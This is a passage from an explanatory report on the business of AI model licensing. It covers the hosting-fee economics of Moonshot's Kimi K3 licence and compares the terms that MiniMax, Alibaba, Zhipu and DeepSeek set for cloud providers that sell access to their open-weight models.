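| K3.1 Pro, faster version | $80 | $24 | $56 |

Moving from K3 to K3.1 Pro cuts the fee by a third, from $18 to $12, so Moonshot would need hosts to sell 50 per cent more tokens to earn as much as before. That could happen, since cheaper models usually attract more use. But a host that can run this workload for $40 a month makes $2 on K3 after paying the fee, and would lose $12 on K3.1 Pro unless the newer model is also cheaper to run. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it is presumably about the same size, and any savings would have to come from more efficient software or hardware.

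Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, expects the price of any given level of ability to keep falling, while models that can do new kinds of work will still sell at a higher price. If he is right, the hosting fee for any one model will shrink steadily. To maintain its income from hosts, a lab will have to keep spending on research and releasing models that are ahead of its competitors'.

Who bears the fee depends on whether the host raises its price. If the host keeps charging $60 for the month's work on K3, it pays the whole $18 itself. To have $60 left after the fee, it would have to charge about $86, because Moonshot also takes 30 per cent of the increase. The customer would then pay about $26 more, which would cover the entire fee.

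Few customers would accept that when Moonshot sells the same model for $60. The lab's own price is a rough ceiling on what hosts can charge, except to companies that refuse to send data to a Chinese lab or value having everything on one cloud. If customers switch to Moonshot's API because of a higher price, the lab loses an $18 fee but earns its own margin on a $60 sale, provided it has the chips to serve them. If they switch to another model, the host loses the sale and the lab loses its fee.

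Most hosts of K3 had not raised their prices by late August. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* found that Together AI and Modal charged about the same as Moonshot, and DigitalOcean slightly less. A host that pays a fee without raising its prices is probably paying it out of its own margin. The article noted that prices for an open-weight model would normally vary more between companies with different costs, but it found no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price. An ordinary explanation is that no host could charge more than Moonshot, and those paying a fee had little room to charge less.

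### How much a lab could earn

In an example from 腾讯科技, cloud platforms worldwide sell $1 billion of Kimi access in a year. A 20 per cent share would bring Moonshot $200 million, and a 30 per cent share $300 million.

A hosting fee could be small relative to Moonshot's revenue target but large relative to its gross profit. If Moonshot reached its target of $2 billion with a gross margin of 15 per cent, it would make $300 million of gross profit from its own sales. A 30 per cent fee on $1 billion of hosted sales would add another $300 million, doubling its gross profit.

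Zhipu's accounts suggest that, at its August rate of sales and first-half API margin, it would make about $390 million of gross profit in a year. Research and development at the first-half rate would cost about $630 million, leaving a gap of roughly $240 million. If hosts paid Zhipu 30 per cent of their sales of its models, those sales would need to reach about $800 million a year to close the gap. That volume is conceivable, since it is half of Zhipu's own annualised sales and Goldman expected worldwide use of GLM-5.2 to be far higher than use through Zhipu's API. The same calculation for MiniMax gives a gap of about $450 million, which would take $1.5 billion of hosted sales to close, nearly twice MiniMax's own annualised sales.

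Both estimates favor the fee. They leave out marketing and administration costs, and they assume research spending stays flat, although Zhipu's rose by about a third in a year and MiniMax's more than doubled. They also assume hosts would sell as much with a fee as without one. J.P. Morgan expected Zhipu to make an adjusted profit by 2028, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

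Three of the numbers needed to estimate K3's hosting income are missing. Goldman's margin estimate covers GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7 Max. K3 has a higher price and costs more to run, so its margin could be higher or lower. It is also unclear how much K3 access other companies sell. Reuters' sources said some smaller clouds had signed agreements like the one Moonshot was seeking from the largest, but did not disclose what share of sales Moonshot would receive. Thirty per cent was an opening demand. At 10 per cent, $1 billion of hosted sales would bring in $100 million, enough to fund about two months of research at MiniMax's rate of spending in the first half.

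### Other ways to earn

A lab's own API is still the most direct way to earn from a model. It also lets the lab see what customers use the model for and sell them other things, but every API sale requires chips to run the model. The Chinese research firm LeadLeo Research Institute argues in *Where China’s AI models really make money* that clouds have also pushed down the prices labs can charge for inference.

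Subscriptions bring in money more predictably, and programmers have been willing to pay for them. Zhipu had more than 242,000 paying developers on its coding plan by early 2026 and raised the price by 30 per cent in February. But a subscriber on a flat price can use a lot of computing power by running long programming jobs. When Moonshot ran short of computing power in July, it stopped selling subscriptions and decided to split them into two plans, one only for coding, to match chips to demand more closely.

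Labs can also install a model on a customer's own computers. Banks, telecoms companies and government bodies in China often prefer this because their data stays in-house. This work resembles hosting for a fee in that the customer supplies the chips, and it has been more profitable than selling tokens. Zhipu's gross margin on it was 37.9 per cent in the first half of 2026, down from 59.1 per cent a year earlier, and revenue from it fell by a fifth. Each installation takes engineers' time, so the business grows only as fast as the lab can staff it. By contrast, a cloud platform that hosts a model can sell it to thousands of customers after one agreement with the lab.

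A lab has the most control when it keeps its best model closed, because it then earns money from every sale, either directly or through a cloud that has agreed to its terms. According to 卜, Goldman's report cited press estimates of a 70 per cent gross margin for Seedance, ByteDance's closed video model. A startup such as Zhipu or Moonshot could not expect the same margin just by withholding its weights, because video and text are different markets and ByteDance has far more money and computing power.

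A startup that closed its models would also give up much of what made them popular. The investor Kevin Xu told The New York Times that many young Silicon Valley companies choose open weights so they can adapt a model to their own product, according to a summary by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. A closed model from a Chinese lab would have to compete for these customers on price and quality alone. Closing the model also wouldn't ease the shortage of chips unless cloud platforms agreed to run it under contract.

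The hosting fee lets a lab keep those users and still charge the companies that make the most money from them. But the lab has already released the weights, so it has only the licence to make a host pay. LeadLeo's analysts wrote that commercial licensing was not yet a mainstream source of revenue for China's open models, and the labs' half-year results are broadly consistent with that. Nearly all of Zhipu's growth came from its own API, and the computing costs for it rose even faster than sales.

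## How does a licence that charges hosts work?

The licence that Moonshot published with Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 requires most companies that sell access to AI models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use K3 commercially. Any hosting fee is part of that agreement, not the licence. Almost everyone else can use the model for free, although the most popular products have to display its name.

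### The Kimi K3 License, clause by clause

Moonshot AI's licence is fewer than 600 words long. It opens with a grant, closely modelled on the MIT licence, that gives anyone with a copy permission, free of charge, to use, change, share and sell the weights, code and documentation. Moonshot also lists rights that matter specifically for AI models, such as fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data). All these rights are subject to five numbered clauses.

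Clause 1 requires every copy to include the copyright and permission notices, so the conditions should still apply to someone who gets the weights from another user. It also requires users to obey the law, a condition that the MIT licence doesn't contain.

Clause 2 is the one that can make a host pay. It concerns model as a service, which Moonshot defined as giving outsiders access to a language model's inference or fine-tuning with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". An ordinary API fits this definition, because a developer can send the model any text and adjust settings such as the maximum length of the answer. Moonshot excluded selling end users a product in which the model only powers particular features, and passing requests on to a model that somebody else hosts.

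A company needs an agreement with Moonshot if it or one of its affiliates operates a model-as-a-service business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

The revenue test counts all the revenue of the company and its affiliates, including sales unrelated to K3 or to AI. A host that earns $25 million from other models and $1,000 from K3 is over the limit. Costs make no difference, so a host that spends $30 million to earn $21 million is also over it. The 12 months can start at any time, so a company can cross the limit in the middle of its financial year. Moonshot allowed no grace period for reaching an agreement.

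The other condition is just as broad, because the model-as-a-service business doesn't have to involve K3. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* wrongly described the rule as applying to companies that run such a business with K3. Amazon sells access to many models through Bedrock, so an Amazon subsidiary that sells groceries would need an agreement before it put K3 in a shopping app. Moonshot didn't define "affiliate", so it is unclear whether a start-up counts as an affiliate of a cloud company that owns, say, a fifth of its shares.

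A company that meets both conditions needs the agreement before it uses K3, or anything derived from K3, "for any commercial purpose", which covers much more than hosting.

The licence contains no fee or percentage. Moonshot reportedly asked the largest American clouds for up to 30 per cent of their sales of K3, but it can ask other hosts for less or turn them away. The licence also contains no rules for measuring or checking a host's sales, so Moonshot has to negotiate those too if it wants a share of revenue.

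Clause 3 requires a commercial product or service that uses the model to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. That revenue threshold is equivalent to $240 million a year and applies to the product's own revenue, whereas clause 2 counts the whole group's revenue over a year.

The display thresholds apply to the product that uses the model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* wrongly applied them to the company. A company with 500 million users could put K3 into a minor app with 2 million users and leave the name off, provided the app didn't earn too much.

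Clause 4 lifts the requirements of clauses 2 and 3 in two situations. The first is internal use, which is narrowly defined: a company qualifies only if it doesn't make the model, its outputs or its underlying capabilities available to third parties. If engineers at a large cloud company use K3 to write code for a product the company sells, customers arguably receive K3's output, so on a literal reading the company needs an agreement. Moonshot may not have intended this, but the wording allows that reading.

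The second exemption covers anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or through "certified inference partners". The licence doesn't define that term or list any partners, but the term presumably means hosts that have signed an agreement. The exemption gives those hosts a selling point, because a large company that buys K3 from them doesn't have to sign its own agreement or display the name, both of which it might have to do if it downloaded the weights itself.

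Clause 5 disclaims all warranties, including any promise that the model doesn't infringe someone else's rights. Kimi K2's disclaimer covered only the software, but K3's also covers the model's outputs. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic and US officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of American models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A host that pays for K3 would presumably want protection against such claims, and would have to get it in the separate agreement.

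### Six cases

The table applies the licence to six users of K3. It assumes that none of them can rely on the exemption for certified partners.

| User of K3 | Needs an agreement? | Must display the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank using K3 internally | No | No |
| Inference start-up with $15 million in annual revenue | No | No |
| Large cloud selling K3 through an API | Yes | Only above the clause 3 thresholds |
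| Large cloud building K3 into its own assistant | Yes | Only above the clause 3 thresholds |
| Router that only relays requests | No | Probably not |
| App with 150 million monthly users | No, unless its owner or an affiliate sells model access | Yes |

The bank doesn't sell access to models, so it wouldn't need an agreement even without the exemption for internal use. The exemption matters more to a bank whose parent group also owns a cloud business. If the bank offered its customers a chatbot based on K3, the use would no longer be internal. The bank still wouldn't need an agreement as long as neither it nor an affiliate sold model access, but a banking app with more than 100 million monthly users would have to display the name.

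The start-up can host K3 for free until its revenue passes $20 million. At Moonshot's prices, the software firm that uses K3 to review its code pays $60 a month, or $720 a year. If the start-up sold nothing else, it would reach the limit with about 28,000 such customers. If it already earned $15 million from other models, it would reach the limit with fewer than 7,000.

One user argued in the discussion section of Moonshot AI's download page for K3 that this exemption was worthless because no company with less than $20 million in revenue could run the model. The user estimated that the hardware would cost around $1 million. A start-up with $15 million in revenue could probably afford that, or rent the machines instead. It would have more trouble competing with hosts that buy far more chips, and it would lose its one advantage, free use of the weights, once it outgrew the exemption.

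A large cloud that runs K3 on its own machines and sells access through an API clearly needs an agreement with Moonshot, which had such customers in mind. It is less clear whether a cloud needs one if it sells K3 but another company runs the model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes such an arrangement. Microsoft handles purchasing, billing and user accounts on Foundry, its platform for AI models, while the inference company Fireworks runs K3. The catalogue page for Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data leaves Microsoft's systems.

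In that arrangement, Fireworks is the first company that needs an agreement. Microsoft could argue that it only relays requests to a model hosted by someone else, but the licence exempts only "mere relaying", and Microsoft also handles the billing. If Fireworks is a certified partner, the exemption for such partners would be a safer defence.

In the fourth case, a cloud company that sells other models through an API builds K3 into its own office assistant. It needs an agreement with Moonshot, because the API makes it a model-as-a-service business, and such a business needs an agreement for any commercial use of K3. This case is the easiest to get wrong because Moonshot doesn't count a product as model as a service if the model only powers particular features. That exclusion covers the assistant but not the API. A phone manufacturer with far higher revenue but no such API could build the same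 assistant without an agreement. The cloud company wouldn't need one either if only its own staff used the assistant.

Routers are the most clearly excluded. Vercel's *Kimi K3 and Kimi K3 Fast with ZDR and US-based providers* describes one router, AI Gateway, which sends K3 requests to hosts including Baseten and Fireworks and switches to another host if one fails. A router that chooses among hosts does slightly more than forward messages, but it doesn't run the model and may never hold a copy of the weights. The licence grants rights to people who obtain a copy, so a router without one arguably doesn't need the licence. The hosts that receive the requests still have to comply with it.

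A router could lose the benefit of the exclusion if its owner changed. Stripe, whose revenue far exceeds $20 million, has agreed to buy OpenRouter, but the deal alone makes no difference because revenue matters only if the company or an affiliate also sells model access. If Stripe later started hosting models, OpenRouter would have an affiliate that sells model access and would need an agreement for any commercial use of K3 beyond relaying.

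The app with 150 million monthly users has to display "Kimi K3", but its owner pays nothing if it has no model-as-a-service business. A general chat app is a harder case than a photo editor because its users can type whatever they like, which arguably gives them meaningful control over the inputs. The exclusion for end-user products probably covers a chat app, but it wouldn't help an owner that also sold developers an API.

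Some app companies would rather not advertise that they use a Chinese model. They can avoid the display requirement by buying access from Moonshot or a certified partner instead of running the weights themselves. This gives them a commercial reason to use a host that pays Moonshot, even if they could lawfully run K3 for free.

### From Kimi K2 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. It attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later generations, according to Graham and Xu. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*.

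Moonshot AI released K2 under its *Modified MIT License* (2025), which repeats the MIT licence's grant and adds one paragraph containing the display requirement, with the same thresholds that Moonshot later used for K3. A cloud of any size could therefore sell K2 without contacting Moonshot or paying it anything. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of licence texts, lists the licence as "Permissive" in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. Willison found that Moonshot kept the paragraph for Kimi K2.5 and changed only the name that products had to display.

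The K3 licence was a clear break from Moonshot's earlier terms, and Willison (2026) pointed out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot no longer called it "modified MIT". The definition of model as a service, the revenue test for whole corporate groups and the exemptions in clause 4 were all new. Moonshot kept almost nothing from its earlier addition to the MIT licence except the display requirement.

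In August, NVIDIA's (2026) catalogue entry for K3 still listed "Modified MIT License" as additional information about the model's terms. A developer who relied on that label and remembered K2 would conclude that hosting was free.

MiniMax already required commercial users to reach terms with it before Moonshot introduced its licence. Moonshot added a precise trigger for hosts and applied it to the most sought-after Chinese model of the summer. Herald Business reported that Kevin Xu, the investor who wrote about the licence with Graham, called Moonshot the first company to spell out such commercial requirements, which gives it too much credit.

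Moonshot used similar terms for its next model, K3.1 Pro. It launched the model through its own products and API on 23 October 2026, promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November, and met that deadline. The Panamanian newspaper Metro Libre reported that K3.1 Pro had its own licence. Large hosts must still sign an agreement with Moonshot, and the most popular products must display "Kimi K3.1-Pro". The thresholds are the same as K3's.

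Metro Libre's summary doesn't mention affiliates, internal use or certified partners, so it confirms the main terms but not that the two licences match word for word. It also shows that Moonshot kept the requirement after three months of dealing with hosts under it.

K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so a host could probably run it on the same machines. Whether a host that had signed for K3 would also be allowed to sell K3.1 Pro would depend on the wording of its private agreement. Moonshot's newer terms don't change the licence on K2, which hosts can keep selling without a fee. The value of the K3 agreement therefore depends on how much customers prefer the newer models to the older ones.

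### Is a model with these terms still "open"?

The word "open" has an established meaning for software. The sixth of ten criteria in the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) Open Source Definition bars a licence from restricting use in a particular field, including business. Mozilla's comparison of open models used the OSI's separate definition for AI.

K3's licence fails the sixth criterion because a large company with a model-hosting business can't use K3 commercially without Moonshot's consent. It probably also fails the fifth, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups, because the requirement depends on a company's size and on what its affiliates do. The licence doesn't ban large hosts, but a company that needs the developer's consent doesn't have the freedom that an open-source licence is supposed to guarantee.

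The argument began with K2, although its licence was much milder. In July 2025, satvikpendem, a user of the technology forum Hacker News, wrote that K2 wasn't open source because Moonshot restricted users above a certain size. Another user compared the clause with Meta's terms for its Llama models, which required products to display "Built with Llama" and set a threshold of 700 million monthly users. The objection to K2 was fairly technical, since its licence only required the most successful products to display a name, and nobody needed permission to sell the model.

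Moonshot has since been careful to call K3 "open weight", and Willison gave the company credit for doing so consistently and never calling its licence "open source". "Open weight" is accurate because anyone can download the weights. Goldman's analysts had also used it for models with licences of this kind.

Moonshot still uses the broader word "open". In its model card for K3, as quoted by SemiAnalysis, it calls the model "the world's first open 3T-class model", meaning one with about 3 trillion weights. The title of its post about K3.1 Pro ends with "Advancing Open Intelligence". Neither phrase is false, but both could easily mislead readers who associate "open" with free commercial use.

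Other companies and news organisations are less careful. Fireworks AI describes Kimi K3 as "open-source" on its catalogue page, although the licence targets businesses like Fireworks. The New York Times called K3 technically open-source, according to Herald Business. The Indian Express wrote that Moonshot had promised in July to release the weights under an open-source licence. If Moonshot did promise this, it broke its promise, but the phrase may be the newspaper's own, since Willison found no such claim in the company's materials.

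Some users objected even to calling K3 "open weight". In the discussion on its download page, one wrote that large companies needed Moonshot's permission to serve the model, which made it "a licensable model essentially". Another replied that the restriction was reasonable because training K3 had taken a lot of people and money, personal use was free, and very large companies could earn a great deal by selling the model.

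The first user has a point about hosts, for whom K3 is close to an ordinary commercial product that they can inspect before they sign. But a bank can run K3 internally, and an app developer with no model-hosting business can build it into a product, so a user went too far in claiming that no company could use K3 without permission. Those companies get most of what a permissive licence would give them, including the ability to keep their data on their own machines and to retrain the model.

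Customers who can't run K3 themselves may lose more. In the same discussion, one user complained that hosts on OpenRouter charged about the same for K3, and blamed the need for Moonshot's permission. Willison counted seven providers on release day, most of them charging Moonshot's own price. By contrast, several OpenRouter hosts sell GLM-5.2, which they can offer without paying a fee, for less than half of Zhipu's price.

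The comparison is suggestive but unfair, because GLM-5.2 had been out for months when OpenRouter listed those offers. K3 is also much larger, so fewer companies can run it cheaply. Still, Moonshot can choose which large hosts are allowed to compete.

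## Which Chinese labs now charge hosts, and which do not?

Moonshot and MiniMax require large hosts of their main open-weight models to get the lab's agreement, which gives the lab a chance to charge. Alibaba adopted similar terms for Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, but it did not release the weights of the next model in that line. Zhipu requires only the very largest hosts of GLM-5.3 to pass a security review, and the clause doesn't mention payment. DeepSeek asks hosts for nothing.

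| Lab and model | Licence | Revenue threshold | Which hosts need the lab's approval | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | Community licence | $20 million a year from products that use the model | Those above the threshold, like any other business | 12 June 2026 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Moonshot's own | $20 million in 12 months | Those above the threshold | 27 July and by 4 November 2026 |
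| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | $50 million in 12 months | Those above the threshold, and large sellers of AI work assistants | 12 August 2026 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | None | None | 14 August 2026 |
| Alibaba Qwen4-Max | Closed | None | All | Not released; launched 16 November 2026 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | Zhipu's own | $10 billion in 12 months | Those above the threshold, through a security review | 25 August 2026 |
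| Zhipu GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | None | None | 26 August 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | None | None | 2026 (preview) |

### MiniMax

Goldman used MiniMax's M-series licence as its example in July. An earlier version, the M2.7 licence, was stricter than the one in the table. It allowed free use only for non-commercial purposes, and a company of any size needed MiniMax's written authorisation before using the model to make money. AboutCode's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* reproduces the M2.7 licence.

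MiniMax relaxed its licence terms for M3, released in June. The community licence requires written authorisation only if a business's products that use M3 earn more than $20 million a year. Businesses below that threshold must notify MiniMax once by email and display "Built with MiniMax M3" somewhere visible, such as their website or documentation. The licence also bans some uses, including any military purpose.

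MiniMax's revenue threshold is the same amount as Moonshot's, but it applies to revenue from any products that use M3. Moonshot's applies to the revenue of the whole corporate group, and only if part of the group sells access to models. A company whose photo-editing app earns $30 million a year would need MiniMax's authorisation to build M3 into the app. It could use Kimi K3 instead without asking Moonshot, provided neither it nor an affiliate sold model access.

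MiniMax's terms may be the easier ones for a large cloud, but that depends on what "product" means, which MiniMax didn't define. Suppose a cloud with billions of dollars in revenue earns $1 million a year from M3. If the product is access to M3, the cloud only has to email MiniMax and use the label. If the product is the whole platform, where the cloud sells dozens of models, it needs authorisation from the first day. The difference could matter a good deal to a host that is just starting to sell the model.

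MiniMax applies similar terms to models that produce music and video. Its Music 3 is a retrained version of Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model with about 8 billion weights, and is free for companies with less than $20 million in total yearly revenue. Larger companies can buy a licence through Comfy. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* describes a fixed monthly licence and a custom one with volume pricing set each year. Neither has a public price. These fees apply to companies that use the models, but they show that MiniMax doesn't always ask for a percentage of sales.

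The video model H3, launched on 31 July, has the same $20 million figure and a further restriction. Nobody in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea may run the weights without MiniMax's approval, according to AI Under Heaven's *MiniMax Just Locked Out the West*. Even tiny hosts there therefore have to approach MiniMax, though customers can still use the model through an API. MiniMax attributed the restriction to uncertain rules on deepfakes and copyright, and its head of developer relations pointed to lawsuits from Hollywood studios.

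MiniMax also earns money by building a model for a customer. 卜 reported that in September the Saudi company HUMAIN released an Arabic model it had commissioned from MiniMax, which built it by training M3 further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. Income from a commission like this doesn't depend on how much any host sells.

### Alibaba

For most of its history, Alibaba dealt with free hosting by keeping its best models closed. It sold the Qwen-Max line, which began in January 2025, through its own API and app, and published the weights of smaller models.

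Alibaba moved further toward closed models in the spring of 2026. Qwen's list of open releases includes a model with 397 billion parameters in February, but only two Qwen3.6 models in April, the larger with 35 billion. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus only through an API, according to BestHub, and also kept Qwen3.5-Omni closed. Zhipu kept GLM-5-Turbo and GLM-5V-Turbo closed. Willison contrasted GLM-5V-Turbo, a vision model, with the openly released GLM-5.2.

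Both companies therefore still offered outside developers some free models, but rival hosts couldn't sell the closed ones without permission.

On 7 August, Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to ask major users of its next open model for a share of their revenue. The story, which The Indian Express carried, cited two unnamed people who said Alibaba was still discussing the rate. Until then, Alibaba had charged for models on its own cloud but let customers run most of its open ones in their own data centres for free.

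Five days later, Alibaba published the 2.4 trillion weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in the Max line that anyone could download. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the licence as similar to the MIT licence, with two additions. Products that pass the same thresholds as in Moonshot's licence must credit the model, and certain businesses with more than $50 million in annual revenue must get a separate licence.

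Those businesses are hosts and companies that sell what Alibaba calls an "AI work assistant". DeepLearning.AI described these products as coding assistants, which are probably the most important case. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) adds that the revenue test covers any 12 consecutive months and that internal use, certain single-purpose tools and tools that aren't for productivity are exempt.

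The rule on assistants goes beyond anything in Moonshot's licence. A start-up that earns $60 million a year from a programming assistant and doesn't sell model access could build the assistant on Kimi K3 without an agreement, but would need one for Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba sells rival products, including the programming tool Qoder and the office assistant QwenWork, so the rule protects those as well as its hosting business.

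#### Why a cloud company would charge other clouds

Free models can bring customers to Alibaba's cloud, so Alibaba may need a hosting fee less than Moonshot does. A small model is better at attracting them than one with 2.4 trillion weights, because a developer can try it on a laptop before renting bigger machines. Hardly anyone can run the larger model at home, so nearly everyone who uses it pays a host, and outside China that host is often one of Alibaba's competitors.

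A fee also limits how far those competitors can undercut Alibaba, which charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max. The software firm that sends 10 million tokens a month and gets 2 million back would pay Alibaba $32. If a rival host spent $25 running the same work, it could make a profit at any price above $25 without a fee. If Alibaba took 20 per cent of the rival's sales (an invented figure, since the rate isn't public), the rival would have to charge $31.25 to break even. Alibaba would then either win the customer or collect about $6 from the rival.

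Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) similarly describes the licence as a way to stop anyone from building a large competing platform on Alibaba's research. The licence terms support that reading, because they apply to Alibaba's most direct competitors but not to other large companies.

eWeek goes too far in predicting that every successful business that starts with the free 27B model will end up paying. A retailer with $1 billion in revenue can run Qwen3.8-Max internally for free. The 27B model also stays under Apache 2.0 however much its users earn.

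Alibaba kept a second advantage over other hosts, because the downloadable model has fewer features than the official version on Alibaba's cloud. The downloadable model handles only text and always reasons before it answers. According to Qwen's model card, the official version offers image input, built-in tools and a million-token context by default. Unless a host's agreement includes the missing features, the host would be paying Alibaba for the right to sell an inferior version.

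#### The next flagship

On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights. The paid-weights approach had therefore lasted for only one flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, released about three months earlier. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the closed release with "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8-Max was the exception. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, another DeepLearning.AI article, had reported that Alibaba normally kept the weights of its top models closed from late 2025 onward.

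Alibaba's reasons for withholding the weights are unclear. It said it had strengthened safety measures amid concern that criminals could use open-weight models for hacking, according to Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026). That concern could explain the decision, though Qatar Day doesn't report that Alibaba gave it as a reason. A commercial motive is at least as plausible. Alibaba can sell the model on its own cloud, so it loses less than Moonshot would by turning other hosts away. It may also have found that few hosts would pay for Qwen3.8-Max, which Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, judged weaker than other models of its size.

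Alibaba still gives away smaller models. It planned to openly release the small and medium versions of Qwen4 one after another, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. On 4 December it released the weights of a 35-billion-parameter version designed to run on a user's own machine, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

### Zhipu

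Zhipu changed its terms after GLM-5.2, Goldman's main example of a model that clouds could host for free. It launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights on 25 August under its own licence.

According to *GLM-5.3*, a close reading by the Italian technology firm noze, that licence follows MIT almost word for word but adds one condition. A company must pass Zhipu's security review before using the model commercially if it or its affiliates sell model access and their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months. Zhipu's definition of model as a service closely follows Moonshot's, including the two exclusions.

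The $10 billion threshold covers Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, but not specialist hosts such as Fireworks and Baseten. Alibaba therefore needs Zhipu's approval to run GLM-5.3 on its Bailian platform, though it can keep selling GLM-5.2 there. Brand and Lambert point out that the English text doesn't define "affiliates". The Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law does define, but that may not reassure an American start-up partly owned by a large technology company.

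The review may be about security. GLM-5.3 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Zhipu held back the weights while selected security partners tested it, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But the threshold is odd for that purpose because it exempts small hosts, and a small host with few security staff seems more likely than Microsoft to let a criminal misuse the model.

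The clause is also commercially useful because it forces the largest clouds to talk to Zhipu, which was already exploring revenue-sharing agreements with global cloud providers. But it doesn't require them to pay a fee. Zhipu must set the scope and method of the review "reasonably", and a cloud that passed could argue that it owed nothing more. The clause gives Zhipu a say over who hosts GLM-5.3, but Zhipu would need a further agreement, or a different licence for a future release, to charge for hosting.

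Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the ordinary MIT licence. It has 321 billion weights, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3. By 2 September, people had downloaded it about 441,000 times, nearly five times as often as the larger model. The licence probably explains little of that gap, because few downloaders of either model have $10 billion in revenue and the smaller model is much easier to run.

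Zhipu had introduced Flash as a free, anonymous model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode. Zhipu served more than 500,000 users at its own expense in the six days before it revealed that the model was its own, according to 卜. The trial was essentially advertising for Zhipu's cloud platform and API, which brought in 86.5 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Zhipu earns money when developers who try a free model go on to buy from it.

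卜 argues that this explains why Zhipu can use the MIT licence while Moonshot has to charge hosts. The figures don't support such a sharp distinction, because Moonshot's API also brings in more than 70 per cent of its revenue, according to the same article. Both labs depend mainly on selling access themselves, and both lose potential customers to hosts. The difference may have more to do with the models, because K3 was harder to replace in July than Flash was in August, when several free models of a similar size were available.

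### DeepSeek and the earlier Western licences

DeepSeek published preview versions of V4-Pro and V4-Flash under the MIT licence, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and is the largest model in the table that hosts of any size can sell without paying a licence fee. DeepSeek used a custom licence for V3 in 2024 but not for V4, so Forkast's August statement that DeepSeek used a custom licence was out of date.

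DeepSeek earns money from its own API, and its prices are well below those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which leaves other hosts little room to undercut it. It also came out of a hedge fund and seems to be under less pressure than the listed labs to show investors new income. DeepSeek could still drop the MIT licence, but until it does, hosts can sell its large model without negotiating with anyone.

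Licences that are free for all but the largest companies began in the West. Meta's community licence for its Llama models allowed free commercial use by companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users, and larger ones had to ask Meta for a licence. A user limit covers social networks and phone makers, which compete with Meta. A specialist host with $500 million in revenue and a few thousand business customers could have sold access to Llama without asking Meta. Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu instead base their limits on revenue and apply them to companies that sell model access, which makes cloud platforms the main target.

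Meta has since dropped this approach. Brand and Lambert noted in September that Meta and Google had both switched their open models to Apache 2.0 as the leading Chinese labs were becoming more restrictive. An American cloud provider that dislikes the new Chinese terms can therefore use American models as well as DeepSeek's, if they are good enough for its customers.

### Do fees apply only to the largest models?

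Labs have mostly restricted their larger models, but size does not fully explain which models they restrict. Alibaba and Zhipu each restricted a large model and released a smaller one from the same generation under a standard permissive licence. That fits Goldman's forecast, which applied only to the best models.

DeepSeek and MiniMax don't fit the pattern. DeepSeek sets no conditions on who may host V4-Pro, which is more than twice the size of GLM-5.3. MiniMax asks large companies to pay for a music model small enough to run on a good home computer. A lab's ability to charge depends on whether customers can find a free substitute, and music models probably have fewer free substitutes than text models.

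Zhipu's revenue threshold is 500 times Moonshot's. A host that earns $30 million a year from selling access to many models needs an agreement for Kimi K3 but not for Qwen3.8-Max or GLM-5.3. Above $50 million, it also needs one for Qwen3.8-Max. Zhipu's review would apply only if the host's revenue reached 200 times that amount.

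## Have the large cloud platforms agreed to pay?

As of early December 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not appear to have agreed to share revenue from Kimi K3 with Moonshot. Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was in talks with all three, but none of them seems to have announced a deal since. Some smaller companies have signed agreements and kept the terms private. Amazon and Microsoft customers can already buy K3, with another company running the model.

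### The talks

Reuters reported on 26 August, citing three people familiar with the talks, that Moonshot wanted up to 30 per cent of the revenue from K3-related services on Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. In return, the platforms could host K3, which Moonshot's licence does not allow without an agreement. The talks were at an early stage, and the sources warned that there might be no deal.

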